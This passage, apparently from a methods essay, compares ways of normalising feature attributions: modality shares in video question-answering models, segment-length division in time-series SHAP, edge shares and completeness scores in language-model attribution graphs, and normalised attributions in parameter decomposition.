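|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 9% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| InternVideo | 10 | 20% | 51% | 36% | 22% |
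| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 30% | 56% | 38% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 16% | 72% | 46% |
| LongVA | 128 | 12% | 7% | 48% | 38% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 14% | 70% | 44% |

VideoLLaMA3 relies on video more than any other model when measured by total share, but it ranks fifth when measured by share per feature, with InternVideo first. The number of frames explains much of this change in ranking. A total share of 20% over 10 frames is about 2% per frame, while 30% over 180 frames is less than 0.2% per frame.

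Pollard and Wray conclude that models undervalue frames compared with text. That fits the models with many frames, but not InternVideo, whose per-feature share for video is well above 33% on EgoSchema. A low value per frame may also mean that neighbouring frames look alike, rather than that the model makes little use of the video. If we showed a model every frame twice and it drew the same information from the longer video, the total for the video could stay the same, but each frame would then get half as much.

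The total share has the opposite weakness. The Shapley values of the 180 frames are close to zero, but taking absolute values stops their sampling errors from cancelling, so the errors can add up to a substantial total.

The masking test removes the whole video, so it does not depend on the number of frames. Masking lowers the accuracy of LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 by the same 26 percentage points, although the total share of one is twice that of the other. FrozenBiLM's accuracy does not fall, but it was already no better than guessing among five options. Fifty questions are too few to rank models with similar drops in accuracy, and accuracy changes only when the chosen answer does. Still, the test gives no reason to trust the ranking of models by either share.

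Comparisons between datasets have the same problem. On two of the datasets, answer options have especially high per-feature shares. Pollard and Wray explain that these options are often shorter, so each word carries more relevant information. A model could therefore treat the answers as a whole the same way across datasets and still get a different per-feature share.

They also added wrong answers to the questions and found that the answers' per-feature share fell while the shares of the video and the question rose. They interpreted this as greater reliance on the video. But adding 20 answers adds many words to the denominator of the answers' average, which could by itself cause much of the fall.

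Masking the video provides a partial check on this interpretation. When the questions had ten extra answers, masking lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema by 40 percentage points, compared with 26 on the original questions, which supports the interpretation. The result on LVBench, which uses videos about an hour long, does not support it, because masking lowered accuracy by 15 points with the extra answers and by 20 on the original questions.

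Both shares are usable for a single question if the author explains what they combine. They can also be compared across questions and models if the numbers of frames and words are similar. If one model has 10 frames and another has 180, it is safer to compare what happens when the whole video is missing.

### Dividing by the length of a segment

A recording, such as one of a patient's heartbeat, can contain thousands of time points. Computing a Shapley value for each takes a lot of computation, so researchers often divide the recording into segments and compute one value per segment. They then need a rule for converting each segment's value into values for its individual time points.

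Suppose a segment of 100 points has a Shapley value of 0.6, and another of 10 points has 0.3. If we copy each segment's value to all of its points, every point in the long segment ranks above every point in the short one, but the long segment's points add up to 60 instead of 0.6. If we instead divide each value by the segment's length, each point gets 0.006 in the long segment and 0.03 in the short one. The totals are then correct, and the points in the short segment rank first.

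In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025), Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues tested this division on five datasets, including hand gestures, eye movements and the brightness of stars, using four classifiers and eight ways of choosing the segments. They scored each explanation by replacing time points in order of attribution and recording how the prediction changed.

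Dividing by length improved the scores in the vast majority of cases. The gains were largest for the eye-movement and star data, where the segments differed most in length. When the segments were equal in length, the scores barely changed, as expected, because dividing every value by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

The improvement is partly due to the test itself, which replaces a certain number of points, so explanations score higher if they put the most effect into the fewest points. In the example above, the best ten points to replace are probably the whole short segment. The long segment still contributed more to the prediction, with 0.6 compared with 0.3.

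Dividing by length also assumes that a segment's effect is spread evenly over its points. If a single spike in an otherwise irrelevant segment of a heartbeat were decisive, neither rule could locate it. The division makes points from segments of different lengths comparable within one recording, but it does not correct for differences in total attribution between recordings or classifiers.

### What the edges of an attribution graph add up to

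The same problems appear when researchers trace influence inside a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the attribution graphs that Anthropic developed for this purpose. To build them, the researchers replace the model's fully connected layers with a large set of learned features that are easier to interpret. Each feature responds to a particular kind of context, such as being inside an acronym, and only a small fraction are active at any one token.

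A graph describes how the model chose one output for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the possible output tokens and the errors, which are the parts of the original layers that the features fail to reproduce. The edge from a source node s to a target node t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is the slope of the target's input with respect to it. This is gradient × input again, with a baseline of zero activation. To make the effects between features linear, the researchers hold the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers at their values for this prompt. The edges into a feature then add up to its value before its activation function.

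These edges have signs and different scales. To find the important parts of a graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the size of every edge and divide by the sum of the sizes of all edges into the same node:

share(s → t) = |A(s → t)| / Σ_k |A(k → t)|

The shares into each node therefore add up to 1. A node's total influence is the product of the shares along each path to the output, summed over all paths. Suppose an output node receives +6 from a feature, −2 directly from a token and +2 from an error. The signed edges add up to 6, but their absolute values add up to 10, so the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. If the feature gets half its input from the token and half from another error, the token's total influence is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

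The error nodes make the totals correct, because with them the activations and outputs of the graph's model exactly match those of the original for this prompt. The errors are unexplained, so their nodes have no incoming edges, and a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. Leaving the output's error out of the denominator would raise the feature's share from 60% to 75% and overstate how much the features explain.

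The replacement score is one of two scores that summarise how much of a graph the errors account for. It is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors. In the example, the token and the errors each have an influence of 0.5, so the score is 50%.

The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from errors, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. This share is 80% for the output node and 50% for the feature. With weights of 1 and 0.6, the average is (0.8 + 0.3)/1.6, or about 69%. This is higher than the replacement score because it counts the step from the feature to the output, even though half of the feature's own input is unexplained.

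The edges and errors already add up exactly, so this completeness score measures how much of the sum has an interpretable source, unlike the integrated gradients property of the same name. Both scores use sizes and ignore signs, so neither shows whether two large inputs cancel. A high score also does not prove that the features work the same way as the original model. The researchers test this separately by changing features and comparing how the two models respond, and the results are mostly consistent, with some deviations.

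### When can we compare two graphs?

Within one graph, shares can be used to rank the direct inputs to a node, but the ranking doesn't reflect influences that the method leaves out. For example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which words the model attends to. The graph holds those attention weights fixed, so a small share doesn't show that a word was unimportant.

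Pruning nodes to make a graph readable also changes the denominators of the shares. With the default settings, pruning leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. If a node lost a fifth of its incoming attribution and we recalculated the shares, a remaining input's share would rise from 8% to 10% even though the model hadn't changed.

Similar prompts are the best candidates for comparing graphs of the same model. The LessWrong forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* proposes asking the model Gemma-2-2B for the capital of every US state and reporting the replacement and completeness scores for each graph and in aggregate. A common template keeps the prompts similar in length and structure, and the scores for each graph would show whether a good average hides some poor graphs.

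Differences in shares between models can also depend on the features that researchers trained for each model. Ameisen and colleagues trained sets of between 300,000 and 10 million features for a small 18-layer model. If a larger set splits one feature with a 20% share into four with 5% each, the largest share falls even though the original model hasn't changed. Similarly, one model could have a higher replacement score than another only because its features fit it better.

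### Scaling by importance and typical activation

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. It splits each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces called subcomponents. For every token, each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if removing the subcomponent would not affect the output.

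The attribution from one subcomponent to another is the product of the source's activation, the slope of the target's activation with respect to the source's, and the source's causal importance. The slope covers only the direct effect, because the method blocks paths through other subcomponents. The causal importance factor removes subcomponents that are active but make no difference.

For a single prompt, the researchers use these attributions without further scaling. To summarise a whole dataset, they add up the attributions and divide by two quantities:

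normalised attribution = (sum of attributions) / (sum of the source's causal importance × typical activation of the target)

The typical activation is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared activation. Suppose one source is fully important at 10 tokens and adds 2 to the target each time. Another is fully important at 1,000 tokens and adds 0.1 each time. If the target's typical activation is 4, the two rules order them differently:

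| Source | Sum of attributions | Normalised attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, 2 each | 20 | 20 / (10 × 4) = 0.5 |
| 1,000 tokens, 0.1 each | 100 | 100 / (1,000 × 4) = 0.025 |

The sum tends to be higher for a source that matters often, while the normalised value tends to be higher for one that matters a lot when it matters at all. The normalised value is a pooled average rather than an average of ratios from individual tokens. The values into one target need not add up to 1, so they aren't shares. Adding another source to the graph therefore doesn't change the existing values, whereas it would reduce the shares in an attribution graph.

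The scaling makes contributions depend on how often the target is active, because the root mean square covers all tokens, including those where the target is inactive. If a target has an activation of 4 at every token, its typical activation is 4, so a contribution of 2 counts as 0.5. If the target reaches 4 at only 1% of tokens and is otherwise zero, its typical activation is 0.4, and the same contribution counts as 5. Influences on rarely active targets can therefore appear stronger.

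Positive and negative attributions can also cancel over a dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compute a second version that uses the size of the target's activation instead of the activation itself. If a source makes positive activations more positive and negative ones more negative, its attributions may cancel in the first version but give a high value in the second. They can still cancel in the second version if the source strengthens the target at some tokens and weakens it at others.

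The normalised values can be used to compare edges across a dataset for one decomposed model. To compare two prompts, the researchers look at which subcomponents remain after pruning. They traced why the model continues "The princess lost" with "her" and "The prince lost" with "his", and got graphs of 150 and 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 in the first graph, 95 also appeared at the same position in the second.

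Even this comparison depends on the pruning method. A less strict method left only six subcomponents for "her", and running the model with just those six raised the word's probability from 0.586 to 0.895. But when the researchers removed the most damaging combination of the supposedly unimportant parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. With the larger graph, the same test left the probability at 0.443. Percentages calculated over the six subcomponents would add up to 100% while leaving out parts that the prediction needs.
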